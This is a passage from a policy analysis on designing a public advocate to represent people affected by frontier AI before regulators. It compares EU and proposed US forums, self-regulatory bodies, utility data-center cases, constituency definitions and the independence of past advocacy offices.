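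The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives outsiders more formal roles but little power. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models and appoints an advisory forum with members from industry, civil society and universities. The forum can write opinions when the Commission or the board of member states asks for them. A European public advocate could seek a seat on the forum, but it would be one member among many, and the Commission would not have to follow the forum's advice.

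The drafting process was more open for the Act's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote the code over several drafts, with nearly a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. An advocate could have objected to each draft line by line, and could do so again if the Commission reopens the text. An advocate would have less access to enforcement. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can lodge a complaint with the Commission about the model's developer, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but the Act gives neither right to a body that represents the public.

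### The bills before Congress

No federal frontier AI bill has become law. Eleven bills from a bipartisan package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take over both chambers in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any bills that haven't passed. The bills are still worth reading closely because a legislator could amend them to create an advocate.

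The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create the best of the proposed forums. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write rules, through notice and comment, on what a developer's safety framework must contain, on licensing the organizations that check developers, and on which changes to a model count as substantial. A loose definition of a substantial change would let a developer add a powerful new feature without publishing a fresh risk assessment. An advocate could file evidence that updates had made earlier models more dangerous, and the Under Secretary would have to address it. The Under Secretary could also raise the size thresholds that bring a developer under the law but not lower them, so an advocate could only argue against an increase.

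An advocate would find it harder to take part in the bill's other decisions. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization, which would report on them at least every six months. Expert panels would advise on granting and revoking licenses. An advocate might know that a license applicant depends on industry money, but the bill doesn't provide for objections from outsiders. The developer would publish a redacted copy of each report. If a redaction looked too broad, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to review it within 30 days. A short amendment could let an advocate request that review too.

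The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, would see all the information the Secretary relied on, and would get a decision within 30 days. Nobody else would have a right to take part. That is defensible in an emergency, but even afterwards nobody else would have a right to argue for keeping the restriction when the developer argues for release. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, and the developer could ask to end it sooner, with an answer required within 14 days. Congress could let an advocate file on renewals and on requests to end an order early without delaying the first order.

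Many people affected by AI would get nothing from these forums. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, so an advocate for job applicants wrongly rejected by software would have no argument to make.

As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers, which could close state forums while opening federal ones. In November the office of Lori Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, outlined a rewrite that would preserve stronger state laws. The full text wasn't yet public at the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

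The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That is barely enough time to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them, so the department might invoke an exception and skip the comments. The department could also order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. An advocate would want the bill to require the department to consult the advocate as well.

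### A supervised self-regulatory organization

The other main proposal would give much of the work to a supervised self-regulatory organization, a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. FINRA does this for American securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google proposed an AI version in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued for one in July. Thomas has described how such a body could operate, with a supervisor built around CAISI, in enough detail to follow a rule through his design and look for places where an advocate could appear.

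Suppose the organization wants a rule on how much testing a model needs before release. Its technical staff would write the draft, with help from employees on loan from the developers. Safety officers from each company would also form a committee that communicates directly with the board. An advocate has no way to take part at this stage, and by the time it ends the companies may have settled most of the technical choices. A statute could fix this by requiring the organization to publish its drafts and take comments before the board votes.

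If the board approved the draft, it would go to the supervisor, which has to approve every rule. This is the best place in the design for an advocate to appear, because Thomas wants the supervisor to give reasons for its rulemaking decisions and wants courts to review disputes. He calls for public comment when the supervisor asks the organization to write a rule, but he doesn't say the same about rules the organization proposes itself. An AI statute should require comment on those too, as in securities regulation, where the SEC publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment before it acts on them.

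An advocate could also seek a new rule. Thomas expects that an organization left to itself would write one set of rules to satisfy the statute and then stop. The supervisor could therefore request a rule on a particular topic by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. An advocate could petition the supervisor to make such a request, but without a duty to reply, the supervisor could ignore the petition, and the advocate would have no decision to challenge.

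Enforcement would mostly happen out of public view. The organization's staff would audit developers and usually try to settle any disputed findings. The few disputes that reached a formal ruling could go to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. These appeals work well for a developer that thinks its penalty is too harsh, but a developer has no reason to appeal if the staff drop a good case or settle it for a light penalty. Thomas expects companies to want each other scrutinized, so a rival might complain, but all of them may prefer a lenient precedent. An advocate would need notice of proposed settlements and a right to raise objections with the supervisor before the settlements take effect.

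Two of the supervisor's other decisions would suit an advocate. The supervisor would set the threshold for membership, initially a model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and Thomas warns that established companies would want to set it to their own advantage. The supervisor would also approve the organization's budget, funded by a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to customers. A dispute over whether the organization was charging too much, or too little to do its job, would be the closest equivalent in AI oversight to a utility price case.

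The courts may shift more of these decisions to the government. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, cites *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, in which a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Frazier argues that an agency should either make decisions to impose sanctions or keep a developer off the market, or promptly review them before they take effect. That would help an advocate, who can rely on public procedures only once a public body is involved, but it would sacrifice some of the speed that makes self-regulation attractive. Frazier would also prefer several specialized bodies, such as one for cybersecurity and another for biological risks, each under a different agency. An advocate would then have to follow all of them with the same small staff.

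### Whether public seats on the board would do the same job

Thomas relies on the board to stop industry from dominating the organization. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. They would have no duty to represent anyone, though Thomas would probably say that their numbers already give the public a voice. A governor counts as independent if they have no material business relationship with a member company, so a retired judge would qualify, and so would an economist who thought that testing rules did more harm than good.

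The selection process also works against committed advocates. A candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects. That is reasonable for people who will judge disputes, but someone known for fighting developers on behalf of users would probably not be selected.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, so if the industry governors vote together, they need only two public governors to win. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe a related worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from public priorities. They want reserved seats for public interest organizations and protected funding for assessments of privacy and other rights.

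Reserved seats would be worth having because a governor sees problems early and, unlike an advocate, can vote. But a governor who argued for one group in every case would be a poor judge of appeals, and one who lost a vote couldn't easily take the board to court. A legislature that could get only one should choose a right to file with the supervisor over reserved seats, because Thomas's plan requires the supervisor to give reasons.

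### What became of the Treasury-backed plan

In July 2026 the administration seemed as though it might build something like this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. Eastland and Cook reported that Trump had not yet seen the proposal.

The administration has since moved in a different direction. In September Bessent told a House committee that large labs must not achieve regulatory capture (Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). The voluntary Accord followed that month. In an interview published on October 3, Bessent said people at the labs had to accept responsibility and urged the industry to police itself, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. No report up to early December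 shows that the White House has adopted the plan or formally dropped it. The task force's report could revive the plan, so a designer should treat it as dormant.

### Data center cases

Public advocates already represent people affected by AI in one kind of proceeding, state utility commission cases about data centers. AI data centers use so much electricity that a utility may have to build new lines and substations to serve them. If a data center closes early or uses less power than its owner predicted, households may have to pay for equipment they never needed. The commission decides who bears that risk, and the advocates described in the earlier sections have the right to appear before it.

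In 2024, the utility AEP Ohio asked the state's utility commission to approve special terms for new data centers. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's public advocate, signed a settlement with the utility and the commission's staff, while companies including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft backed a rival one. The commission chose the first in July 2025. Under its terms, new data centers above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve for up to 12 years, so a company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 pays for 85. The outcome can't be credited to the advocate alone, because the utility and the staff supported the same settlement.

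Indiana's advocate, the Office of Utility Consumer Counselor, reached a similar result by settling with Indiana Michigan Power, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The state commission approved the settlement in February 2025. Under it, very large new customers must sign contracts for at least 12 years and pay for at least 80% of their contracted capacity.

More of these cases may follow. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would direct state regulators to consider making data centers above 100 megawatts pay the full added cost of the grid upgrades they need. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats then blocked it. The bill would give an advocate a very good forum, because it would work through a 1978 federal law that requires a commission considering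 such a standard to hold a public hearing and make a written decision based on the evidence.

These offices represent people who pay electricity bills, many of whom may never use a frontier model. The offices' mandate is also limited to those bills. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel can argue about who pays for the power used to train a model, but it has no mandate to ask whether the model is safe.

### Forums ranked by readiness

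The ranking is current as of December 2026. Existing forums rank above those that Congress would have to create, unless an advocate would have nothing to influence in the existing forum.

| Rank | Forum | Who decides | Who may take part | What an advocate could file | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Utility cases on data centers | State utility commission | The utility, large customers, existing advocates and other parties | Testimony, settlement terms, appeals | Nothing for electricity costs, but model safety is outside the case |
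| 2 | State reviews and rules on frontier AI | State agencies and legislatures | Varies; California's review takes input from government bodies | Evidence on definitions, comments on any proposed rules | A duty to answer in California's review, and a way to contest company frameworks |
| 3 | Federal Trade Commission settlements | The commission | Anyone, for 30 days | Comments on a proposed order | A settlement with an AI company |
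| 4 | EU code of practice and advisory forum | European Commission | Invited participants and appointed members | Comments on drafts, opinions on request | A duty to answer, and a right to complain about developers |
| 5 | FRONTIER Act rulemakings | Under Secretary of Commerce | Anyone | Comments and technical evidence | A law, and rights in licensing and emergency cases |
| 6 | Self-regulatory organization | Board, then supervising agency | Mainly member developers | Objections to rules, budgets and settlements | A law, comment on all proposed rules, and notice of settlements |
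| 7 | AI Kill Switch Act rules and orders | Department of Homeland Security | Anyone on the rules, if the department takes comments | Comments on shutdown requirements | A law, a longer deadline, and a role in shutdown orders |
| 8 | Super Intelligence Force | Task force of senior officials | Groups the task force consults | A written submission | A binding decision and a duty to answer |
| 9 | CAISI tests, the White House review and the Accord | Developers, sometimes after talks with officials | Developers, officials and hired auditors | Comments when CAISI asks for them | A public decision, a record and a deadline |

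## Defining whom the advocate represents

The statute that creates a public advocate defines whose interests the office represents (its constituency) in proceedings such as a rulemaking on model testing, and whether it must also weigh anyone else's (its mandate). Legislators can easily confuse the two because narrowing either one makes the office more partisan.

### Single mandates and wide constituencies

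If a legislature told an AI advocate to argue for users "with due regard to the competitiveness of developers," developers would send the office economic studies and complain whenever a filing neglected their competitiveness. Most users would send nothing, because each would gain too little to justify the effort, and the office would probably come to favor the developers. A single mandate to represent users prevents this by giving the office no duty to the developers.

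A single mandate can still cover a wide constituency. An office that represents every electricity customer has no duty to the utility's shareholders, but its clients include both steel mills and pensioners. Both groups want the utility to collect less money. Once the commission has fixed the total, though, every dollar it takes off a mill's bill is added to other customers' bills, and the office must choose which clients to support or take no position. Conversely, a law could create an advocate for children alone and still require it to weigh the costs to industry.

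Most American legislatures chose a wide constituency. Stein found in 2012 that 27 states told their advocates to defend the public interest generally. Another 12 named residential, small business and farm customers, and only five named residential customers alone. Nebraska left out high-volume customers, and Missouri chose people who would otherwise lack adequate representation. (That makes 46, one more than the 45 states Stein counts, perhaps because Stein treats the District of Columbia as a state in the same discussion.)

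An advocate for "the public interest" may not have a single mandate. Like the utility commission Barvick described, it has to determine what the public interest is before it can argue anything.

### The case for a narrow constituency

Stein wants legislatures to limit an advocate's constituency to the people who most need help. Once a state has an advocate, customers who used to complain to the commission can complain to the advocate instead, which takes no more effort and may get them an expert's help. Businesses with a trade association can do the same, and they are better at it. If both belong to the constituency, households have to compete with businesses for the advocate's attention. They are then no better off than before, and they also have to monitor the advocate while the utility keeps lobbying the commission directly. Stein warns that households may waste their limited effort on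 influencing one agency that is only trying to influence another.

Excluding organized customers from the group the advocate represents removes that contest, and they lose little because they can hire their own lawyers. But the evidence for this argument is weak, because studies of electricity prices disagree about whether households or businesses gain more from an advocate.

People in the constituency can also lose their own legal claims. Stein cites a 2001 Arkansas case in which customers wanted refunds from a gas company. The attorney general, acting as their advocate, had already signed a settlement without refunds, and the appeals court held that the customers had therefore had their chance to litigate the question. An advocate for people affected by AI could likewise sign away the claims of people who had never heard of the office. A statute can prevent this by keeping private claims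 outside the office's settlements, although companies will then offer less to settle.

### New Brunswick's new mandate

The Canadian province of New Brunswick recently moved from a wide constituency to a narrower one. The Legislative Assembly of New Brunswick's *An Act Respecting a Public Intervener for the Energy Sector* (2013) set the wide one. It created a public intervener, a lawyer who argues "in the public interest" before the Energy and Utilities Board, which sets the province's electricity rates. The act forbids the intervener to represent any customer or class of customers, or to settle any matter that is for the board to decide. The ban on settling makes sense because the intervener has no client to settle for.

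In May 2026, after an independent review of the indebted public utility NB Power, the government introduced a bill to replace the intervener. The Legislative Assembly of New Brunswick's *Energy Sector Consumer Advocate Act* requires a new advocate to argue only for residential customers, small businesses or both. The advocate may settle cases if the board approves.

The bill received royal assent on June 12, according to the Legislative Assembly of New Brunswick's *Journal of Assembly* (2026). Only its budget provisions took effect immediately, and the rest requires a government proclamation. Lexpert's *New Brunswick government publishes action plan addressing NB Power review recommendations* reports that the office should open at the start of the 2027–28 fiscal year.

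Peter Hyslop, who served as public intervener two decades ago, told the CBC that the change gives residents and small businesses "a fighting chance" (Poitras, 2026, *Liberal bill creating energy advocate ‘quite progressive,’ ex-intervener says*). The opposition's energy critic, Kris Austin, told reporters that he expected the office to be neither good nor bad and that people wanted lower rates (Ridder, 2026).

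The Canadian Federation of Independent Business, which lobbies for small businesses, welcomed the change. It said it had long asked for it because the intervener "could not represent the specific interests of any group." Small businesses therefore have a lobby that worked to get them into the new constituency, while households have nothing comparable. By Stein's reasoning, the province reduced the problem by excluding the steel mill but did not eliminate it.

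Some customers may no longer be represented. *New Brunswick's plan won't help lower power rates, critics say* (Chilibeck, 2026) describes the old intervener as representing all NB Power customers, including at the hearing on a disputed gas and diesel plant at Tantramar. A large factory can send its own lawyer to the next such hearing, but a school or a food bank may not be able to, and neither is clearly a household or a small business. The act leaves both definitions to regulations, so the cabinet can widen or narrow the constituency without a vote in the legislature. An AI statute should define the advocate's constituency in its text, because otherwise groups will lobby the officials who write the definition.

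The narrower constituency still includes people whose interests conflict. NB Power wants to pay solar households less than the retail price for the electricity they send to the grid, and to charge them $13 a month for each kilowatt of their highest daytime or evening use. The number of customers in the solar program has grown from 465 in 2023 to more than 2,100, and the utility argues that other customers are covering part of solar households' grid costs (Rohilla, 2026, *NB Power says current solar model no longer sustainable*). The head of a solar association replied that a short burst of heating on a winter morning could add over $250 to his monthly bill. Both groups are residential customers, so an advocate for residential customers can't support one group's position on these charges without opposing the other's.

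The act partly addresses disagreements among constituents by letting the advocate delegate the job of representing either residents or small businesses, so that each class has its own representative. It doesn't specifically provide for a split among residents. An AI statute should provide for splits within a class, since its constituents will probably disagree more often than people who pay the same electricity rates.

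### The people affected by frontier AI

A utility advocate can find its constituents in the utility's billing records. There is no such list of the people affected by frontier AI, and each of the main groups is hard to define.

Users are the most obvious group for the advocate to represent. The term also covers companies, such as a bank that spends millions on access to a model, so a statute meant to cover only people should say "individual users". Children are easier to identify, although legislators still have to choose an age limit. Quebec's commissioner for children's rights, for example, covers everyone under 25 (Saint-Arnaud, 2026, *Quebec children's welfare commissioner kicks off tenure with three investigations*).

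Workers displaced by AI may not know that AI displaced them. An employee whose job is automated can usually tell, but a graduate whom nobody hires can't tell whether AI is the reason. Unions represent some workers, but not most workers in the United States.

People judged by AI systems, such as applicants for loans or welfare benefits, often have no contract with the developer and may never learn that a model was involved. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Between Niti and Nyaya* that federal agencies were instructed in 2024 to notify people about some uses of AI and let them opt out, but that the April 2025 replacement dropped both requirements.

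Utility advocates already represent neighbors of data centers in disputes over electricity bills, but they have no mandate over noise or traffic. If the new advocate also represents people exposed to a catastrophe such as an AI-assisted pandemic, its constituency becomes the whole public, including the developers' own staff.

The remedy is to define the constituency partly by interest. One person may use a chatbot at work, own shares in its developer and be at risk from a pandemic. A utility advocate represents households as electricity customers, even if some own the utility's stock. An AI advocate could likewise represent everyone's interest in avoiding physical harm, and leave the company's lawyers to represent their interests as shareholders.

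A legislator can look for missing groups using what Gaikwad and colleagues call the standing gap. They compare the publics that a policy document names with the people on its membership roster, witness list and drafting body. For an AI rule, this would mean listing every group that the agency's proposal mentions and crossing off those that filed comments. The remaining groups are candidates for the advocate's constituency. This method misses any group that the proposal doesn't mention.

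### Three draft mandates

Each of these drafts is a single mandate, in the sense that none requires the office to consider developers' profits. They differ in constituency.

- All the public: "The office shall represent the public in proceedings on frontier AI."
- Unrepresented individuals: "The office shall represent individuals whose interests no paid representative is presenting in the proceeding."
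- Listed groups: "The office shall represent individual users, children under 18, workers displaced by AI, people subject to decisions made with AI, residents near data centers, and people exposed to catastrophic harm."

Suppose a new model could help researchers design treatments for a disease that affects 30,000 people, but tests suggest it could also help somebody make a dangerous virus. The regulator proposes six more months of testing. The developer objects, and so does a patients' charity with its own lawyer.

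Under the first draft, the advocate has to decide whether six months of delay is worth the reduction in risk, which is the regulator's question. One head of the office might argue for release and the next against it, and both would be following the statute.

The second draft gives a clearer answer. The patients have a lawyer, so the office argues for people who might be exposed to the virus, and the regulator hears each case from someone who believes in it. The answer is less clear if the charity stays away. The developer also wants an early release, but it has no duty to patients and might accept a deal that reserved the model for its richest customers. The patients therefore count as unrepresented, and the office has clients on both sides.

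The third draft leads to an answer only because its drafters forgot patients. A patient who takes a drug that the model helped design may never use the model, so she isn't on the list, and the office argues for more testing. If the list had included patients, the office would again have had clients on both sides.

The table applies the drafts to four other cases.

| Hard case | All the public | Unrepresented individuals | Listed groups |
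|---|---|---|---|
| Users must prove their age, which protects children but costs adults some privacy | The office strikes its own balance | The office stays out if child-safety and privacy groups both send lawyers | The office has clients on both sides |
| Employers must give six months' notice before replacing staff with AI, which raises prices | The office strikes its own balance | The office argues for non-union workers, and has a conflict if nobody represents customers | The office argues for workers, and for customers only if they use the AI |
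| Scammers clone the voices of people who have never used AI | The office can argue for the victims | The office can argue for the victims if nobody else does | The victims fit no listed group until the legislature adds one |
| A bank wants weaker monitoring of how it uses a model | The bank can lobby the office as part of the public | The bank is outside the constituency | The bank is outside the constituency |

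The second draft works best, mainly because it has the office represent people who would otherwise have no representative in the proceeding. But a developer could exploit it by funding a friendly "AI safety" group that asked for very little. People exposed to misuse would then have a paid representative, and the office would have to withdraw. The statute should therefore not count any representative who takes money from a company with a stake in the proceeding.

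A developer could also spend months disputing whether a group lacked representation. The legislature can avoid most of this by letting the office decide the question and barring separate appeals on it. New Brunswick's act similarly bars courts from reviewing the advocate's refusal to examine a complaint.

The second draft's other weakness is harder to fix. The office's clients change from case to case, so it could argue for a delay in one proceeding and against a delay in another. Its staff would learn less about any one group, and ordinary people would struggle to know whether the office represented them. The third draft's list can help if the legislature uses it as a checklist. In each proceeding, the office would have to state in writing which listed groups had no paid representative and whether it would act for them. It could still act for groups that weren't on the list.

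A legislature mainly worried about one group, such as children, could reasonably ignore all three drafts and create an advocate for that group. The office would not represent most of the people affected by frontier AI, but it would know its clients well.

### Finding out what constituents want

Complaints are the cheapest source of information. *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a national portal, possibly run through the association of state attorneys general, where people would report their experiences with AI products. Staff would screen out fake reports and keep personal details out of published summaries. An advocate could use the reports to spot a problem before any agency opened a proceeding on it.

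Frazier acknowledges that the people who write in may not resemble the public, and wants the portal to ask for good and neutral experiences too. That would help, but bad experiences can still be heavily overrepresented. Suppose an update harms 2% of a product's million users and helps the rest. If one in 50 of the harmed users writes in and one in 5,000 of the others does, the portal receives 400 reports of harm and 196 of benefit. About two thirds of the reports describe harm, although only 2% of users were harmed. An advocate should therefore treat complaints as evidence that a problem exists and use other sources to estimate how many people it affects.

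Complaints also can't come from people who don't know that a model judged them. Nobody can report a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

Public hearings let constituents explain their views at length. Texas requires its utility advocate to plan hearings to collect public input, and Pennsylvania lets a substantial number of people petition its advocate in writing to take up an interest, as Stein notes. Hearings favor people with free time and strong opinions, and an organized group can fill the room. Petitions would suit an AI advocate because they let people raise subjects the office has missed. They would work better if the office had to publish a reply. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish a duty on an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke, and a mandate alone creates only the duty.

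A random survey reaches people who would never come to a hearing. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about three percentage points. If only 100 of them have had a job application rejected by software, the margin for that group is about ten points, so the office would need to sample that group separately. The questions also have to state the trade-off. Almost everyone will say yes to more safety testing, so the office would learn more by asking how many months' delay to a medical model people would accept in return for halving a stated risk.

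Most people haven't thought about that trade-off before a pollster calls. A citizen panel addresses this by bringing together perhaps 40 randomly chosen people for several days to question experts from different sides and make recommendations. The panel's views are better informed than a survey's, but 40 people are too few to measure public opinion precisely, and whoever writes the briefing papers can steer them. An advocate with a small budget might convene one panel a year on a trade-off it expects to meet repeatedly, such as speed against testing, and use surveys to check whether the wider public agrees.

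### Representing people who disagree

Gaikwad and colleagues cite the planning theorist Paul Davidoff, who argued that no single public interest exists. If he was right, an official who claims to speak for the public is choosing which of its members to speak for, though nobody elected her to do so. This is a serious objection to the first draft mandate, and it also applies to narrow constituencies, as New Brunswick's solar dispute shows.

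However, when a proceeding depends on facts, an advocate who checks the company's figures can serve people on both sides. For example, households with solar panels and their neighbors both lose if the utility has miscalculated the cost of the grid.

The advocate's job is harder when its constituents disagree and it has to choose a side. Lawyers in American class actions face a similar problem because they can represent thousands of people, and courts can split a class into subclasses with separate lawyers when its members' interests conflict. An AI statute could take a similar approach. If constituents broadly agreed, the advocate's office would argue for what they wanted and report how many disagreed. If they were closely divided, it would either file evidence without recommending an outcome or pay for an outside lawyer for each side. The second option is expensive, so the office would have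 to save it for important cases.

Following the majority isn't always fair. Suppose 95% of users want a chatbot to reply faster, but the change would make it unusable for the 5% who rely on a screen reader. An advocate who argued for the change would help shut out the people with the most to lose. The statute should let the office give extra weight to a minority that faces a much larger loss, and require it to say in the filing that most of its constituents wanted something else.

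## Placing the office in government and protecting its independence

After deciding whom the advocate represents, a legislature must decide who can appoint and dismiss the head of the office and who funds it. Whoever holds these powers can weaken the office without changing its mandate. Stein gives the example of a governor who relies on utility companies at election time and so has a reason to undermine an advocate that opposes them.

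### Where states put their advocates

Stein's 2012 survey found state advocates in five places. His counts add up to 48 for 45 states, so he probably counted a few offices twice.

| Location | States in 2012 | Who usually appoints the head | Usual source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the regulator | 10 | The utility commission in four states, the governor in six | The regulator's budget or a levy on utilities |
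| Attorney general's office | 15 | The attorney general | The attorney general's budget or a levy on utilities |
| Elsewhere in the executive | 18 | The governor, a department head or a board | The state budget or a levy on utilities |
| Separate nonprofit corporation | 3 | A board that members elect | Members |
| Legislature | 2 | The legislature | The state budget |

Whoever appoints an official can generally also dismiss them, unless a statute provides otherwise. Thirteen states gave the head of the office a fixed term of two to six years. Six said explicitly that whoever appointed the head could dismiss them at will.

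An advocate inside the regulator is cheap to run because it can share the regulator's building and experts. But the regulator has a reason to keep the advocate small, because it has to answer every filing the advocate makes. In an extreme version of this arrangement, Missouri's general counsel both defended consumers and gave the commission legal advice. The legislature eventually recognized the conflict and moved the consumer work to a separate office. California's commission kept its advocate but voluntarily separated the advocate's staff from its own. Stein suspects that the two staffs still talk more than they should, and he found no record of anyone suing to keep them apart.

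The federal equivalent for AI would be an advocate in the Commerce Department. CAISI is already there, and the FRONTIER Act would add the Under Secretary whose rules the advocate would most want to contest. The Secretary of Commerce would then supervise both the advocate and the Under Secretary.

An attorney general has many lawyers and, in most states, answers directly to voters. But the attorney general may also have to defend the utility commission in court, so an appeal by the advocate can put the office on both sides of the same case. Five states added consumer representation to the attorney general's duties, where it can get less attention when other work is more urgent. Another nine created a specific post for it.

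Offices elsewhere in the executive avoid these conflicts but can face others. By 2012 Missouri's advocate was in the Department of Economic Development, whose director appointed the advocate. A department that wants companies to invest in the state may not welcome an advocate who opposes those companies. About half the offices in this group sit outside any department, but they can still come into conflict with the governor.

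Governors have the least control over an advocate that is either a nonprofit corporation, whose members choose its leaders, or an office under the legislature, as in Florida and Montana. But the nonprofit has to keep recruiting members, and the legislature's advocate has to keep the support of legislators.

### Three federal advocates

Three federal advocates, each limited to one industry, operated in the 1970s.

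The Office of the Consumer Advocate grew out of a complaints section at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated air fares. In 1974 the Board renamed the section and gave it party status, the right to take part in proceedings as an airline could. The office couldn't challenge the Board in court, and the Board controlled its budget and staff. In 1976 the office had three lawyers, four economic researchers and $220,000, less than a tenth of what the big airlines spent that year on outside lawyers for the Board's proceedings.

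The office knew what annoyed passengers because it still handled their complaints, mostly about damaged luggage and overbooked flights. When it sent the Board a paper on luggage, the Board did nothing until the Senate took up the issue. The office came to prefer formal filings, which were harder for the Board to ignore.

The office had little success with fares. It took part in nine fare cases and won two, including only one of the five in which airlines wanted an increase. The Board set fares using methods from a five-year study, which left little room for argument. The office's director, Jack Yohe, told senators that he balanced passengers' interests against those of airlines and regulators. An advocate isn't supposed to do that, although Stein acknowledges that Yohe may have said it to avoid provoking the industry. The office disappeared when Congress deregulated air travel and phased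 out the Board.

The second advocate was created during a railroad crisis. In 1973 Congress set out to combine several bankrupt northeastern railroads into one company, Conrail. Many towns could have lost their rail service, and few could afford to send anyone to Washington to object. A planning office inside the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, created the Office of Public Counsel to help these towns. Seven lawyers and four support staff followed the work of the agencies and courts. Outside lawyers on contract explained the plans at regional hearings, reported people's views to Washington and helped rail users form local committees.

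This office could only contribute comments to the planning office's reports, but it impressed Congress, and Senator Vance Hartke called it an "unqualified success." Its task ended in 1976.

Congress then replaced it with the Office of Rail Public Counsel, which looked much stronger. The new office was independent of the railway regulator, had its own line in the federal budget and could go to court. The president would appoint its director to a four-year term, with the Senate's consent.

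The statute gave the president 60 days to find a director. President Ford didn't appoint one, and the Justice Department concluded that the regulator couldn't appoint a temporary one. The Senate didn't hold its hearing on Howard Heffron's nomination until late 1977, so the office lost almost two years.

Once it was running, the office helped secure a requirement for speed indicators in locomotives that carried hazardous materials. Stein found no victories in price cases. The office took part in one court case that reached a decision and another that the Supreme Court declined to hear. It had too little money to hire technical consultants or to send lawyers out regularly, as its predecessor had done. In proceedings on coal transport, it asked for the views of the Edison Electric Institute and the National Coal Association, trade associations that could easily speak for themselves. A House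 committee criticized it for this in a 1980 report. Congress cut the office's funding that year from $1.85 million to $1.2 million and authorized no more after that, though the office existed on paper until 1995.

Legislators turned instead to a bureau inside the railway regulator to put evidence for the public on the record. The regulator restricted the bureau's access to evidence in one case and refused to let it develop the record in another.

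### Stein's test of independence

Stein asked whether advocates do better when they are independent of the regulator. He counted an advocate as successful if the regulator's decisions favored the advocate's constituency. He focused on price cases because nearly all advocates can join them.

Stein relied mainly on a 1989 study of local telephone rates by Robert Mayer and colleagues for his evidence on the states. Independent offices got the best results for consumers. Attorneys general and divisions inside the commission did less well, with no statistically significant difference between the two. Stein does not report how large the gaps were. He used congressional records for the federal offices, including the aviation office's two wins in nine cases. He concluded that independence makes state advocates more effective but seems to hinder federal ones. He tentatively suggests that a national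 constituency is too large and varied to rally behind an independent office when the office needs a director or a budget.

The finding on states is plausible, but as with the electricity studies, pressure from the legislature may explain part of it. Stein also thinks attorneys general have become better advocates since the study, because they have hired technical staff.

The federal finding is much weaker. Only one of the three offices was independent, and if independence made no difference, that office would still have had a one-in-three chance of coming last. The offices' jobs were also too different to compare. The Office of Public Counsel, which Stein considers the most successful, never took part in a price case, so his main measure doesn't apply to it. It had one temporary task that Congress wanted done. The aviation office lost most of its fare cases even though it was inside its regulator.

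The second rail office's failure may even be an argument for more independence. The regulator couldn't control the office, but it depended on the president to appoint a director and on Congress to fund it every year, and both let it down. A law could have reduced the damage by letting a career deputy run the office until a director took over and by funding it through a levy.

Stein's advice to stay in touch with constituents rests on the same three offices, but it is more useful because it is easy to see why it would work. The first rail office paid lawyers to visit towns and ask what they needed. The second mostly didn't, and it listened to organized interests instead. A federal AI advocate would face the same temptation, since developers and their trade associations would be the easiest groups to reach.

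### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changes

Until 2026, Congress normally protected the head of an independent agency by setting a fixed term and letting the president dismiss the person only for a reason such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that Congress can't protect members of the Federal Trade Commission this way. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision Congress had relied on when it created such agencies.

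A fixed term alone would give an advocate little security. The Court reads the early history as allowing Congress to limit how long an official serves while still letting the president remove the official before the term ends.

The main uncertainty is whether an advocate exercises executive power. The Supreme Court pointed to the commission's powers to write binding rules, decide cases against companies and sue on behalf of the United States. An advocate has neither of the first two. The Court declined to define the limits of executive power, but it contrasted the power to seek relief in court with powers "of an investigative and informative nature," which may merely help Congress legislate.

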